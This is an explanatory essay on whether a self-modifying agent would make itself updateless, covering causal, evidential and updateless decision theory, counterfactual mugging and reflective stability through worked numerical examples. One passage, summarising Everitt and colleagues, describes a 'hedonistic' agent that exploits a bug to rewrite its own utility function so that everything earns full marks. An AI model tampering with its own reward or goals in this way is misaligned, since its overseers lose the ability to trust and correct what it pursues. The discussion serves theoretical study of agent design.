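# Would a self-modifying agent become updateless? The argument from reflective stability

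## Deciding by acts, deciding by policies, and rewriting oneself

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options, given what it believes and values. An agent is anything that chooses, whether a person or a computer program. Decision theorists mostly take the agent's way of choosing as given and ask which option it should pick. But a program with access to its own code can also change the way it chooses. Some writers on decision theory and artificial intelligence think that such an agent would make itself *updateless*, meaning that it would adopt the plan that looks best by its beliefs at the time of the change and keep to it whatever it learned afterwards. Their argument relies on the idea of *reflective stability*. Roughly, a decision procedure is reflectively stable if an agent that uses it does not want to replace it.

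### Acts and policies

The usual rule for choosing is to maximize expected utility. A utility is a number that represents how much the agent values an outcome. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the outcome's probability given that option, then adds the products. It chooses the option with the highest total. *Updating* means revising probabilities based on observations, then choosing the best action according to the revised probabilities.

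Suppose a farmer looks at a barometer each morning and must either harvest that day or wait until the next. Before looking, he thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely tomorrow. The barometer reads low on 80% of the mornings before rain and on 20% of the mornings before a dry day. Harvesting today is worth 6. Waiting is worth 10 if tomorrow is dry and nothing if it rains. An updating farmer compares the two options after looking. A low reading raises the probability of rain to 80%, which makes waiting worth 2, so he harvests. A high reading lowers it to 20%, which makes waiting worth 8, so he waits.

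The farmer could also have decided the night before by choosing a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each possible observation. With two readings and two actions, there are four policies. Low and high readings are equally likely, so a policy's value is the average of what it yields on each. The best policy, harvesting on low and waiting on high, is worth 7 and is also what the updating farmer does. The two methods agree because what he earns after each reading depends only on what he does after that reading, so he can find the best policy one reading at a time.

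Now suppose a merchant has dealt with the farmer for years and can tell how he would respond to either reading. On mornings when the barometer reads high, the merchant pays the farmer a bonus of 5 if he judges that the farmer would have waited had the reading been low.

| On a low reading | On a high reading | Value without the merchant | Value with the merchant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Harvest | 6 | 6 |
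| Harvest | Wait | 7 | 7 |
| Wait | Wait | 5 | 7.5 |
| Wait | Harvest | 4 | 6.5 |

Always waiting is now the best policy. But a farmer who updates on a low reading will still harvest, because the merchant pays no bonus on such a morning, so waiting is worth 2 and harvesting 6. The environment is now *policy-dependent*, meaning that what happens in it depends not only on what the agent does but also on what it would do in situations that may never arise.

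In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that wherever the two methods differ, the agent that chooses policies does better, because it can always imitate an updating agent, while an updating agent can't always imitate it. This is right if we measure "better" by the probabilities the agent had before it looked. But once the farmer has seen the low barometer, he expects to lose 4 by keeping to the best policy, and much of the dispute in the literature is about whether he should still judge by his earlier probabilities.

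The merchant is a *predictor*, a party that forecasts what the agent would do and acts on the forecast. Thought experiments often make the predictor infallible for convenience, but it need not be. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an AI whose programmers know its workings well enough to predict its choice with 90% accuracy, which is already enough that the AI has to take the forecast into account. If the agent is a program, the predictor may simply read its code. The *scan* is the moment when a predictor obtains the code, or whatever else it bases its forecast on. Whether an agent changes itself before or after the scan will matter a great deal.

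### Causal, evidential and updateless decision theory

The phrase "probability of the outcome given the option" hides a disagreement. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes the expected utility of an act *a* as

EU(*a*) = Σ cr(*w* : *a*) · u(*w*),

where the sum runs over all the possible ways *w* the world might be, u(*w*) is the utility of each, and cr(*w* : *a*) is a placeholder for the agent's confidence in *w* on the supposition that it does *a*. Different readings of the placeholder give different decision theories. The standard case for telling them apart is Newcomb's problem. A nearly perfect predictor has put a million dollars in a box if she foresaw that you would take that box alone, and has left it empty if she foresaw that you would also take a second box, which always holds a thousand.

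*Causal decision theory* (CDT) tells the agent to choose the option with the best effects, holding fixed whatever the choice does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* lets the probabilities used to calculate expected utility vary with the option only to the extent that the option makes a causal difference. This can be made exact with a diagram of causes and effects, by cutting every arrow that leads into the agent's action, setting the action by hand, and working out what follows downstream. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already filled the first box or left it empty, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. It gets a thousand dollars more than if it had left the second box, but it almost always finds the first one empty. Soares and Fallenstein described CDT as the academic standard but complained that it is underspecified, because nobody has said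 how to draw the diagram for an agent whose "action" is really the joint behaviour of a great many transistors.

An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* (EDT) chooses the option with the highest expected utility conditional on its choosing that option. It takes one box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. The philosopher David Lewis objected that such an agent is managing the news, picking acts because they would be good signs and not because they do any good. Soares and Fallenstein add that EDT has a technical problem when an agent is certain that it will not take some action. That action then has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on it are undefined.

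CDT and EDT both evaluate acts by probabilities that the agent has already updated on its observations, and under both theories the farmer harvests on a low reading. Whether to update is a separate question from whether to count causes or evidence.

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) is Wei Dai's proposal that an agent choose what is best by its prior, the probabilities it has before any observation, without conditioning on what it observes later. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a program that knows its own source code S, receives an input X containing all its memories and sense data, and must return an output Y. Dai models every world the program cares about as another program, which may run S somewhere inside it. The agent considers how all of these worlds would go if S answered X with Y, and returns the Y with the highest expected utility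 across them. If a predictor in some world runs S on X to make a forecast, the forecast counts among the consequences. Worlds in which the agent never receives X keep their full weight.

A UDT agent still responds to evidence. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls, where the agent scores points for accurate forecasts of each draw. After one red ball has come out, the best response to the input "one red so far" is a probability of 4/9 for red on the next draw, the same answer an updating agent would give. In Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, the agent picks one response at a time, while in version 1.1 it picks the whole policy at once.

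Soares and Fallenstein separate two ideas in UDT: the agent chooses a policy before looking at its observations, and it treats its choice as determining the output of its algorithm everywhere that algorithm runs, including inside a predictor's simulation. Only the first idea makes an agent *updateless*, meaning that it chooses the policy that is best by an earlier set of probabilities and follows it whatever it later observes. An updateless agent can still reason causally about its policy's effects, and in some of the blackmail cases an agent that does so chooses differently from a UDT agent.

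### Choosing a successor

A *precommitment* is an act that fixes now what one will do later. If the merchant has not yet formed his judgement, the farmer would gain by binding himself this evening to wait tomorrow, whatever the barometer reads. He expects 7.5 if he binds himself and 7 if he doesn't, so the binding is worth up to 0.5 to him.

Meacham distinguishes two things people might mean by such binding. In the first, the agent has an extra act available, and performing it leads straight to the outcome a given plan would have produced. In the second, the agent has no extra act but has unusual willpower, and always does what it planned. The extra act changes the result, but willpower doesn't help an agent that always follows its decision theory. Such an agent would have followed a plan that agrees with the theory anyway, and carrying out a plan that conflicts with the theory would mean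 no longer being an agent of that kind.

An agent can benefit from binding itself even when nobody is predicting its choices. Meacham discusses a case due to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one after another at ever shorter intervals. Each piece she eats gives her utility equal to its size, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting any given piece leaves her better off, so if she follows CDT or EDT she accepts them all and ends up at −9. If she could have bound herself to stop after the first hundred, she would have had nearly the whole apple and avoided the loss.

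For a program, the extra act is a *rewrite*, or self-modification, in which the agent changes its own decision procedure. The resulting agent is its *successor*. The reasoning is the same whether the old agent edits its own code or builds a new machine and hands over control. The options are the possible successors, including the agent as it already is, and the agent ranks them using its current decision theory and its *rewrite-time beliefs*, the probabilities it holds at that moment. A CDT agent ranks successors by what each would cause, while an EDT agent ranks them by what it should expect given that it picks each one. The successor need not follow any theory that a philosopher has defended, and could be a long table that lists an action for every possible observation.

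When an agent using decision theory X rewrites itself, the resulting agent is usually called *son-of-X*. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, describes a CDT agent that can write the code of a new agent and expects that agent to face Newcomb's problem. The CDT agent writes a son-of-CDT rather than another CDT agent. The successor is named for its origin, and how it decides depends on the beliefs and the timing in each case.

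An agent can want a different successor for reasons that have little to do with the merits of its decision theory. Meacham mentions an agent that knows that a coin landed heads and also knows that it will have forgotten this by the time it can bet. It would like its later self to bet on heads anyway, but the problem is its memory rather than its decision rule. An agent that expects its values to change, or expects to give in to temptation, has similar reasons to restrict its later choices. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update in the standard way, keep the same utilities, and follow their decision rule without slips. If such an agent still wants to replace its rule, the rule is defective by its own standards.

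### Consistency and stability

An agent is *reflectively consistent* if it is willing to approve a successor that decides as it does, even if it might approve others too, and *reflectively stable* if it is willing to approve only such successors. In *Reflective stability*, Eliezer Yudkowsky defines an agent as stable "in some regard", so one must say which feature of the agent is supposed to survive the rewrite.

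Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility is good enough. It will agree to build another satisficer if it expects the result to be good enough, so it is reflectively consistent. But it might also agree to build a maximizer, which always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, since a maximizer's results will presumably be good enough too. The agent has no reason to prefer either option, so satisficing is not stable.

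His example of stability is an agent that values only the number of paperclips in the world. It will build only successors that also value only paperclips, because any other successor would make fewer of them. Its goal is terrible but stable. Showing that a way of deciding is stable therefore shows that an agent which has it would keep it, but leaves open whether any agent ought to have it. The same agent can also be stable in one respect and unstable in another. A paperclip maximizer that follows CDT and expects to face Newcomb's problem, with paperclips in the boxes, has every reason to keep its goal and a good reason to replace its decision theory.

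### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Brian Skyrms raised the question in 1982. In a passage that Meacham quotes, he pointed out that choosing a decision method for a whole series of problems is itself a decision problem, to which one can apply the method being examined. Sometimes the method recommends a rival. If it does not, Skyrms called it *self-recommending*. In Meacham's version, the behaviour of someone who follows the method must be among the behaviours that the method ranks best. This is closer to reflective consistency than to stability, since it allows for ties. Meacham finds that neither CDT nor EDT meets this condition in every case, even when he sets aside forgetful and weak-willed agents.

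Soares and Fallenstein credit Simon Burgess (2004) with explaining that CDT itself favours paying for the chance to precommit. Burgess divides Newcomb's problem at the point where the predictor gathers her information. Before that point, the agent can still influence what goes into the opaque box, and it should commit to taking only that box. Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea of choosing by whole policies to the philosopher David Gauthier (1994).

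Dai's post appeared on the online forum LessWrong on 13 August 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, and did not yet use the name UDT. Dai wrote it partly because Yudkowsky had been discussing a "timeless decision theory" there without publishing the details. In the comments, one reader suggested a rule very close to the idea of a rewrite. When the program receives an input, it should work out what response its creator would have written for that input, given unlimited time to compile a table of the best response to every input, and then give that response. The commenter thought the rule was reflectively consistent but was unsure how it related to Dai's.

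In Yudkowsky's own account, which followed in 2010, a timeless agent chooses as though it were determining the result of the computation it runs, everywhere that computation occurs. He also argued that a causal or evidential agent that could modify itself would choose to imitate a timeless one on a large class of problems.

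## The argument, worked through on a coin toss

The merchant's bonus depends on what the farmer would have done on a different kind of morning. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduced the thought experiment of that name, which has the same structure but only one choice. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a version with convenient numbers. Omega, a being that can predict the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows the rules and trusts Omega, and for simplicity its utility is the number of dollars it gains.

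| Policy | On heads | On tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$10 | +$100 | $45 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the paying policy is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45. After heads, paying is worth −$10 and refusing is worth nothing. Nesov adds that the deal is unique and that the agent will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to protect. An updating agent therefore refuses, whether it follows CDT or EDT, because it already knows that the coin did not land tails and that it won't get the $100. (This assumes the agent is sure that it isn't itself a simulation that Omega is running to make the forecast. If it had doubts about that, it might pay in the hope of earning the $100 for the real agent.)

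In Nesov's version, you would lose $100 or win $10,000, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. A commenter on his post compared this to deciding whether to repay a neighbour for a lottery ticket. A company is selling the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery for $100 each. You are out, so your neighbour buys one for you, and it loses. The ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it, and some readers thought they would owe him the $100. Others answered that you might pay to keep a friend who could do you the same favour again, and that he might have given you a winning ticket whether or not you would have paid for a losing one. Neither point applies to Omega, because it is not a friend, will not repeat the offer, and pays only those who would have paid.

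Omega doesn't have to be infallible either. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai writes the problem as a short program in which Omega's forecast is a subroutine, and the agent has to judge the forecast's accuracy by examining that subroutine. Suppose the forecast is right with probability *q*, whether the agent would pay or refuse. The paying policy is then worth −5 + 50*q* and the refusing policy 50(1 − *q*), so paying is better whenever *q* is above 55%. With Nesov's stakes, the threshold is 50.5%.

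### The premises

Now suppose the agent can rewrite itself before Omega scans it and before the coin lands. The argument that it would make itself updateless has four premises.

1. The agent ranks its possible successors by expected utility, using the beliefs it holds at that moment.
2. For every policy, the agent can have a successor that follows it. The rewrite costs nothing, and the successor reliably does what the policy prescribes.
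3. Payoffs depend only on which policy the agent has, and not on how it came to have it.
4. The agent gives some probability to meeting a problem like Omega's, where the best policy differs from what an updating agent would do.

The first premise applies the usual rule for choosing to one more choice. It leaves open whether the agent follows CDT or EDT, and here the difference doesn't matter. Becoming a payer before the scan causes Omega to predict payment, and it is also evidence that Omega will predict it. (If the scan comes first, the two theories can disagree.)

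The second premise is strong, and people rarely satisfy it. Someone who resolves to pay Omega has only formed an intention. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, argues that an intention does not bind the later self, and he suspects that people overestimate how far their intentions commit them. When people do keep to their plans, he thinks, something else usually helps. Someone who has promised to keep a secret has a conscience that makes telling it unpleasant, and someone who has worked up the will to go to the gym finds it easier to carry on than to turn back. He doubts that such feelings would make him leave money behind in a version of Newcomb's problem where he could see into both boxes.

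A program that edits its own code is better placed, provided it can tell what the new code will do. Nesov describes a cruder method, in which someone who knows about the deal in advance signs a contract to forfeit $1,000 if he refuses to hand over the $100. Even an updating agent would then pay, because refusing would cost it more. Unlike a rewrite, which changes only how the agent responds to the payoffs, the contract changes the payoffs themselves.

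The third premise is the assumption of fairness. It would fail if Omega gave the $100 only to agents that had never edited their own code, since a rewritten agent would lose the prize even though it was willing to pay. The fourth premise requires only that the agent's beliefs do not rule such problems out altogether. The agent doesn't need to expect Omega, or even to have heard of it.

### From the premises to the policy

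Let *p* be the agent's beliefs when it rewrites itself, and let V(π) be the expected utility, calculated with *p*, of having policy π. Payoffs depend only on the policy (premise 3), so any successor that follows π has expected utility V(π), however its code works. The agent can choose any policy without penalty (premise 2), and it maximizes expected utility by its current beliefs (premise 1). It therefore adopts the policy that is best according to *p*, or one of the best if several tie.

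Premise 4 ensures that this makes a difference. Suppose the agent assigns Omega's game a probability of one in a thousand, and that being a payer affects nothing else. Then becoming a payer is worth 4.5 cents to it. Because the rewrite is free, the agent makes it even for this small gain.

The coin now lands heads, and the successor knows it would save $10 by refusing to pay. It pays anyway, because a successor that refused would have a different policy, which the original agent would not have chosen because it was worth $0 before the toss. The same is true of a successor that is set to pay but would rewrite itself to refuse as soon as it saw heads. Demski and colleagues count self-modification among the actions that a policy can prescribe, so the original agent has already taken a second rewrite into account when it evaluates a successor.

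The successor can be a program rather than a table of responses. When an observation arrives, the program works out what the policy that was best by *p* prescribes, so nobody has to list the observations in advance. The program may record that the coin landed heads, but it doesn't use this to revise the weights by which it compares policies.

In *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification* (2015), Demski calls it straightforward that an agent would rewrite itself to be updateless, since that just means choosing what you would have wanted yourself to choose according to your prior. He discusses a gambler called Sandy, to whom Omega offers bets at favourable odds. Omega cannot force her to pay when she loses, so it only bets with her if it predicts that she will pay. If Sandy updates, she would keep her money after a loss, so Omega never bets with her. Omega does bet with her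 if she is updateless, because she then pays her losses on ordinary events such as coin tosses.

But the argument doesn't show that every such agent would become a payer, because the best policy depends on what else the agent expects to meet. Another commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, who rewards exactly the people who would have refused Omega. Suppose No-mega's reward is also $100, and the agent is about to open a box containing No-mega with probability *r* and Omega otherwise. Paying is worth 45(1 − *r*) and refusing is worth 100*r*, so the agent should make itself a payer only if *r* is below 9/29, or about 31%. One reader said he expected to meet neither of them and so would not precommit either way. But if he thought the two equally likely, refusing would be the better policy under the argument's premises, because a refuser would gain $100 from meeting No-mega, while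 a payer would gain an average of only $45 from meeting Omega.

### Agents with nothing to gain from a rewrite

The argument also has a converse. Suppose that premises 1 to 3 hold for an agent and that no rewrite would bring it any gain. If it leaves itself alone, it will still respond in some way to each thing it might observe, so it already has a policy, π₀. Leaving itself alone is worth V(π₀), and the best rewrite is worth the highest V of any policy. Since the rewrite gains nothing, the two values must be equal. The agent's own policy is therefore already best by its present beliefs, and it will act on that policy whatever it observes.

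An agent that would refuse to pay Omega after heads does not meet this condition on the evening before the toss, because it could gain $45 by changing itself. An agent that sincerely plans to pay but would reconsider on seeing heads doesn't meet it either, because π₀ consists of what the agent would actually do.

The converse concerns how an agent acts and implies little about how it works inside. An agent might revise its probabilities after each observation, pick the best action given those probabilities, and still follow the best policy. The farmer did this before the merchant came along, and in many ordinary environments an updating agent has nothing to gain by rewriting itself. Where the best policy and the updating choice differ, an updating agent expects to gain from a rewrite, so it isn't stable.

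If two policies are tied for best by the agent's beliefs, the agent may be willing to replace one with the other, in which case its particular policy is not stable. It will still approve only successors whose policy is best by the beliefs it holds when it chooses them. The argument shows that the agent is reflectively stable in this sense.

### Which beliefs count

An agent that rewrites itself in this way is updateless from then on. It chose its policy using probabilities that reflected what it had learned before the rewrite. Anything it learns later can determine which of the policy's instructions applies, but cannot change the policy.

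The policy the agent commits to depends on what it knows when it rewrites itself. If it thinks that heads has probability *h*, the paying policy is worth 100(1 − *h*) − 10*h*, or 100 − 110*h*, in dollars. With a fair coin this gives $45. If the agent learned before the rewrite that the coin was weighted to land heads 95% of the time, paying would be worth −$4.50, and the agent would rewrite itself to refuse. If it had already seen heads, *h* would be 1 and paying would be worth −$10. Two agents with the same values and starting beliefs can therefore commit to opposite policies if one rewrites itself later, after learning more.

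An agent that becomes updateless uses the beliefs it holds when it modifies itself, rather than going back to the ones it started with. A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes such an agent as updateless with respect to "the prior you have at the time of the modification". Soares and Fallenstein reach the same conclusion about CDT. They argue that at time *t*, a CDT agent should modify itself to choose from then on by the standard it holds at *t*. Without the rewrite, its preferences would stay the same, but it would keep working out the consequences of its options from a new starting point, and so would come to pursue something different from what it wanted at *t*.

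The readers who argued about No-mega disagreed partly about which beliefs to use. One pointed out that once Omega is standing in front of you, you can be nearly certain it is Omega, so the chance of No-mega hardly matters. Another objected that an updateless agent should have set its policy beforehand and should never revise it. For an agent that rewrote itself before it opened the box, the second reader is right, and *r* keeps the value it had then. If the agent thought No-mega was 40% likely, it committed itself to refusing, and it will refuse Omega even though it now knows that No-mega was never in the box. An agent that had not rewritten itself would also refuse, but only because it would be comparing a loss of $10 with no loss.

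### Why an ideal agent never gains by waiting

If a rewrite fixes the beliefs the agent will use to choose, delaying the rewrite might seem wise. An agent that waited a year would know more, so it would choose its policy using better probabilities.

But "wait, learn, then choose" is itself a policy that the agent can adopt now. Suppose the agent plans to wait for some observation *o* and then adopt a policy that depends on *o*. This plan assigns an action to everything the agent might observe, including what it sees while waiting. Demski and colleagues treat memory as part of the observation, so a policy can make today's action depend on something the agent saw last year. The plan is therefore one of the policies the agent compared at the start, and its value cannot exceed the highest V. If it is the best policy, the agent can commit to it immediately, and otherwise waiting loses the difference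 in V between the plan and the best policy.

Suppose the agent waits until the coin has landed before it decides what to become. On heads it will make itself a refuser, and Omega, who can foresee this, will pay nothing on tails. Waiting is therefore worth $0, while rewriting itself before the toss is worth $45. The agent loses because it uses its knowledge of how the coin landed to choose what kind of agent to be. Knowing the result is not itself a problem, since an agent that made itself a payer before the toss also uses the result, to tell whether it has to pay.

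The agent loses nothing by waiting from Monday until Sunday to rewrite itself if it is certain that nobody will scan it this week and that nothing else this week depends on its policy, provided that on Sunday it would still choose the policy that is best by Monday's beliefs. But an ideal agent, which can work out at once which of a vast number of policies is best, never gains by waiting, and any chance that a predictor will obtain its code in the meantime gives it a reason to act now. A limited agent may need time to find the best policy, so it can benefit from waiting.

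### Learning under a fixed policy

A policy is a function of what the agent observes, so the best fixed policy will usually make the agent respond to evidence. In Dai's urn problem, the agent could fix its whole forecasting function before the first draw and still match an agent that revised its beliefs with every ball. It could find a good function, he suggests, by generating a great many at random and keeping the one with the best average score.

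Demski and colleagues describe a version of counterfactual mugging in which the way Omega makes its forecast determines which evidence matters. The coin now has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely. Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses, say ten, before the toss that counts. If *k* of them land heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is (*k* + 1)/12. Paying is worthwhile only if this probability is below 10/11, the point where 100 − 110*h* reaches zero.

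Suppose first that, when the coin lands tails, Omega asks what the agent would have done on heads after seeing the same practice tosses. The agent can then choose a separate response to each run of tosses. After nine heads out of ten, the probability of another head is 10/12, so the best policy still pays. After ten out of ten, it is 11/12, just above the threshold, so the best policy refuses. This policy is worth about $45.08 before the practice tosses, while paying every time is worth exactly $45. If the agent commits to this policy at the outset, it will later act exactly like an agent that uses the practice tosses to estimate the bias and then treats the final toss as still undecided.

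Now suppose that on tails Omega ignores which practice tosses occurred and gives the $100 with a probability equal to the total probability that the agent would pay, taken over all the runs it might have seen. If the agent refuses after ten heads, it saves about 83 cents in expectation, because ten heads have a probability of only 1/11 beforehand. But refusing also lowers its chance of the prize by 1/11 whenever the final toss is tails, which costs it about $4.55 in expectation. The best policy is to pay regardless of what the practice tosses showed.

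The agent sees the same tosses in both versions and can form the same opinion of the coin. If a passer-by who made no forecasts offered it a side bet after ten heads in a row, it would bet using a probability of 11/12 for heads, even in the version where it ignores the ten heads when dealing with Omega. Demski and colleagues conclude that an agent using UDT 1.1 acts on a piece of information, as an updating agent would, exactly when Omega takes that information into account in its forecast.

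### Committing, being stable, and being right to pay

The case for updatelessness can refer to any of three claims. The first is that an agent able to rewrite itself would commit to the policy that is best by its beliefs at the time. The second is that only agents that act on such a policy are stable. The third is that an agent ought to act on such a policy even if it never committed to it. The derivation supports the first claim, and its converse supports the second. Neither shows how an agent should act if it never had the chance to commit.

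Nesov's original problem is about an agent of that kind. It first hears of the game when the coin has already landed and Omega is asking for the money, so it can neither sign a contract nor rewrite itself in time. Nesov asks whether giving up $100 for a benefit that exists only in a counterfactual counts as winning. An agent that had rewritten itself years earlier would already have a policy for this case, even if it had never heard of Omega, because the policy would cover every situation to which the agent had given any probability. It would pay if, by its beliefs at the time of the rewrite, paying was part of the best policy. But this doesn't settle what an agent should do if it never rewrote itself.

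Under UDT, as Demski and colleagues describe it, you take the action you would have wanted to commit to if you had considered that you might end up in this situation. They also consider a decision theory in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another. Anyone who accepts this as a standard of rationality has a reason to pay even without a prior commitment. DiGiovanni does not accept it. He agrees that an earlier self who can bind a later one should do so when it helps, and that it might even be reasonable to talk yourself into updatelessness beforehand. But if the earlier self did not bind the later one, he sees no reason for the later self to act against its own best judgement.

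Both positions are compatible with every step of the derivation. If the agent in Nesov's problem can rewrite itself after it has seen heads, the premises imply that it should keep its money. Given its beliefs at that point, its best policy is to refuse to pay Omega this time. If it expects to meet other predictors like Omega and none like No-mega, its best policy also includes paying them when it loses their coin tosses.

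## Ordinary environments, where an updating agent has nothing to rewrite

An agent gains from rewriting itself only if some other policy is worth more to it than the one it already has. An updating agent has such a policy available when it faces Omega's coin toss, but usually not when it deals with weather, shops or ordinary coins, because its payoff there does not depend on what it would have done in other circumstances.

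### Why choosing after the observation is usually enough

Let P(*o* | π) be the probability that the agent observes *o* if it has policy π, and let E[*u* | *o*, π] be the utility it can then expect. The value of the policy is

V(π) = Σ P(*o* | π) · E[*u* | *o*, π],

where the sum runs over everything the agent might observe. This is true of every policy in every environment, but it only makes choosing easier under two further conditions. The policy must not affect how likely each observation is. And what the agent gets after an observation must depend on the action it takes then, and not on what it would have done after a different one. If both conditions hold, the sum becomes

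V(π) = Σ P(*o*) · E[*u* | *o*, π(*o*)],

where π(*o*) is the action that the policy prescribes after *o*. Each action now appears in only one term, so the agent can find the best policy by making each term as large as possible on its own. P(*o*) is the same whichever action it takes, so it only has to pick the action with the highest expected utility given *o*. An updating agent does this anyway, and it can wait until it has seen *o* before it starts.

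Suppose a commuter reads the weather forecast each morning and can buy an umbrella that lasts one day for 4. The forecast is for rain on 40% of mornings, and on those days it rains 75% of the time. After a dry forecast, it rains 10% of the time. Getting wet is as bad for him as losing 20. After a rain forecast, going without an umbrella therefore means an average loss of 15, so he buys one. After a dry forecast, the average loss is only 2, so he doesn't. This policy is worth 0.4 × (−4) + 0.6 × (−2) = −2.8, and none of the other three policies does better. Buying after a rain forecast gains him 0.4 × (15 − 4) = 4.4 on average, whatever he would do after a dry one.

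The first condition doesn't rule out an agent that makes many decisions, even though what it does today affects what it sees tomorrow. The argument still works if the agent's policy affects the world only through the actions it actually takes. Everything that follows from today's action, including tomorrow's observations and the agent's responses to them, then counts as part of the payoff after today's observation, and the agent can work backwards from its last decision. It will do the same things whether it plans everything on the first morning or works out each step when it gets there.

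### A seller who knows the policy

Suppose the umbrella stall has a new seller who can foresee how the commuter would respond to either forecast. She charges 3 if he would buy an umbrella whatever the forecast, and 6 otherwise. He knows how she sets the price, but he doesn't see it when he buys because she bills him at the end of the month.

| After a rain forecast | After a dry forecast | Value at a fixed price of 4 | Value when the price depends on the policy |
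|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | Buy | −4 | −3 |
| Buy | Don't buy | −2.8 | −3.6 |
| Don't buy | Buy | −8.4 | −9.6 |
| Don't buy | Don't buy | −7.2 | −7.2 |

The best policy is now to buy every day. An updating commuter still won't buy after a dry forecast, because an umbrella costs at least 3 and going without costs only 2. The terms of the sum are no longer independent, because buying on dry-forecast mornings lowers the price on the others. It adds 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 to his average daily cost but saves him 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. He doesn't count that saving when he decides what to do after a dry forecast. A rewrite that made him buy every day would be worth 0.6 a day to him.

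If the seller displayed the price, the first condition would fail as well, because the price would be part of what he observes and his policy would affect whether he sees a 3 or a 6.

The seller also changes what the forecast is worth. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* discusses a theorem in L. J. Savage's decision theory, which holds that an informed decision, judged beforehand, never has a lower expected utility than an uninformed one. At the fixed price, the commuter would buy every day if he had no forecast, at a cost of 4, so the forecast saves him 1.2. With the new seller, he would still buy every day without a forecast, because going without an umbrella costs 7.2 on average and buying one costs at most 6. She would therefore charge him 3. If he reads the forecast and updates on it, his average cost rises to 3.6. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because in Savage's framework the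 outcome depends only on the chosen act and the state of the world, while the seller's price also depends on what he would do on other mornings. A commuter who chose a whole policy could read the forecast without being worse off, since he could still choose to buy every day.

### Models in which nobody reads the program

Some formal work on self-modification concludes that a rational agent will not modify itself, which seems to contradict the argument for updatelessness. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) was worried that agents might alter their own goals to be satisfied with less. In his model, the agent responds to each history of actions and observations by choosing both an action and the policy it will use next, which can be its present policy. He proves that the agent always keeps its present policy if it discounts the future at a constant rate, changes policy only for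 a strict gain, and acts in an environment that can neither read nor write its program.

The proof uses the same separation as the umbrella sum. Suppose the agent would gain by switching to another policy. Then the new policy must make a better choice than the old one after at least one possible next observation. But the old policy already picks the best available combination of action and further policy after every history, so no such observation exists. The proof would fail for the commuter and the new seller, because the gain from buying after a dry forecast comes on other mornings. Hibbard rules the seller out by denying the environment read access to the program. His agent is an updating agent, since it revises its predictions as its history grows, and it is stable because nobody can scan it.

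Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show how much depends on the way the agent evaluates a rewrite. They compare three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future outcome by the utility function it will have at that point. If it plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it edit its own goals, it will give itself a utility function that awards full marks for everything.
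- An *ignorant* agent judges by its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions. It is indifferent to rewriting itself and might do itself serious damage by accident.
- A *realistic* agent judges by its present utility function and takes into account that its successor will do the choosing. It leaves its chess goals alone, because a successor that was pleased with every move would win fewer games.

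The realistic agent is the one that satisfies the first premise of the argument for updatelessness. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions by the original utility function. It may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations. Hibbard had shown only that some optimal policy never modifies itself, and he needed a tie-breaking rule. The later theorem covers all optimal policies, however they break ties.

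The theorem too relies on an assumption that excludes predictors. The agent's observations may depend on its actions in the world but not on its changes to itself. Everitt and colleagues describe this as mainly a technical assumption, reasonable if the agent's internals are secure. For an agent that expects to be scanned, however, the conclusion depends on this assumption. The theorem also allows a successor to behave badly in situations that could arise only if the agent had acted differently earlier. For example, a program that always takes the bus could contain a terrible rule for driving. The rule is harmless if nobody reads the program, but an insurer who could read it might charge more because of the rule.

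Even without predictors, some agents would want to change themselves. Many learning programs occasionally choose a random action to avoid missing a better one. If a realistic agent estimates that these random choices lower its expected utility, it may rewrite itself to stop exploring. An agent whose designers meant its utility function to change as it learned would have a reason to freeze its current one. In both cases, the rewrite replaces a rule that did not maximize the agent's present expected utility, so neither case is an argument against updating.

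### When the environment responds to the policy

In a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies *Newcomblike decision processes*, where the next state and the reward can also depend directly on the agent's policy, which may include random choices.

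Their main example is a self-driving car. Suppose its makers let it choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, while other drivers don't know which style it is using. Careful driving would probably do better, because having fewer accidents would outweigh the extra travel time. Now suppose the makers sell thousands of these cars, all of them careful. People learn that the cars rarely take risks and start to cut them off. Journeys take much longer than they did in the experiment, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment compared careful days with aggressive ones while other drivers' beliefs about the car stayed fixed, much as the commuter compares his options on a dry morning while ignoring how his answer affects the price on wet ones.

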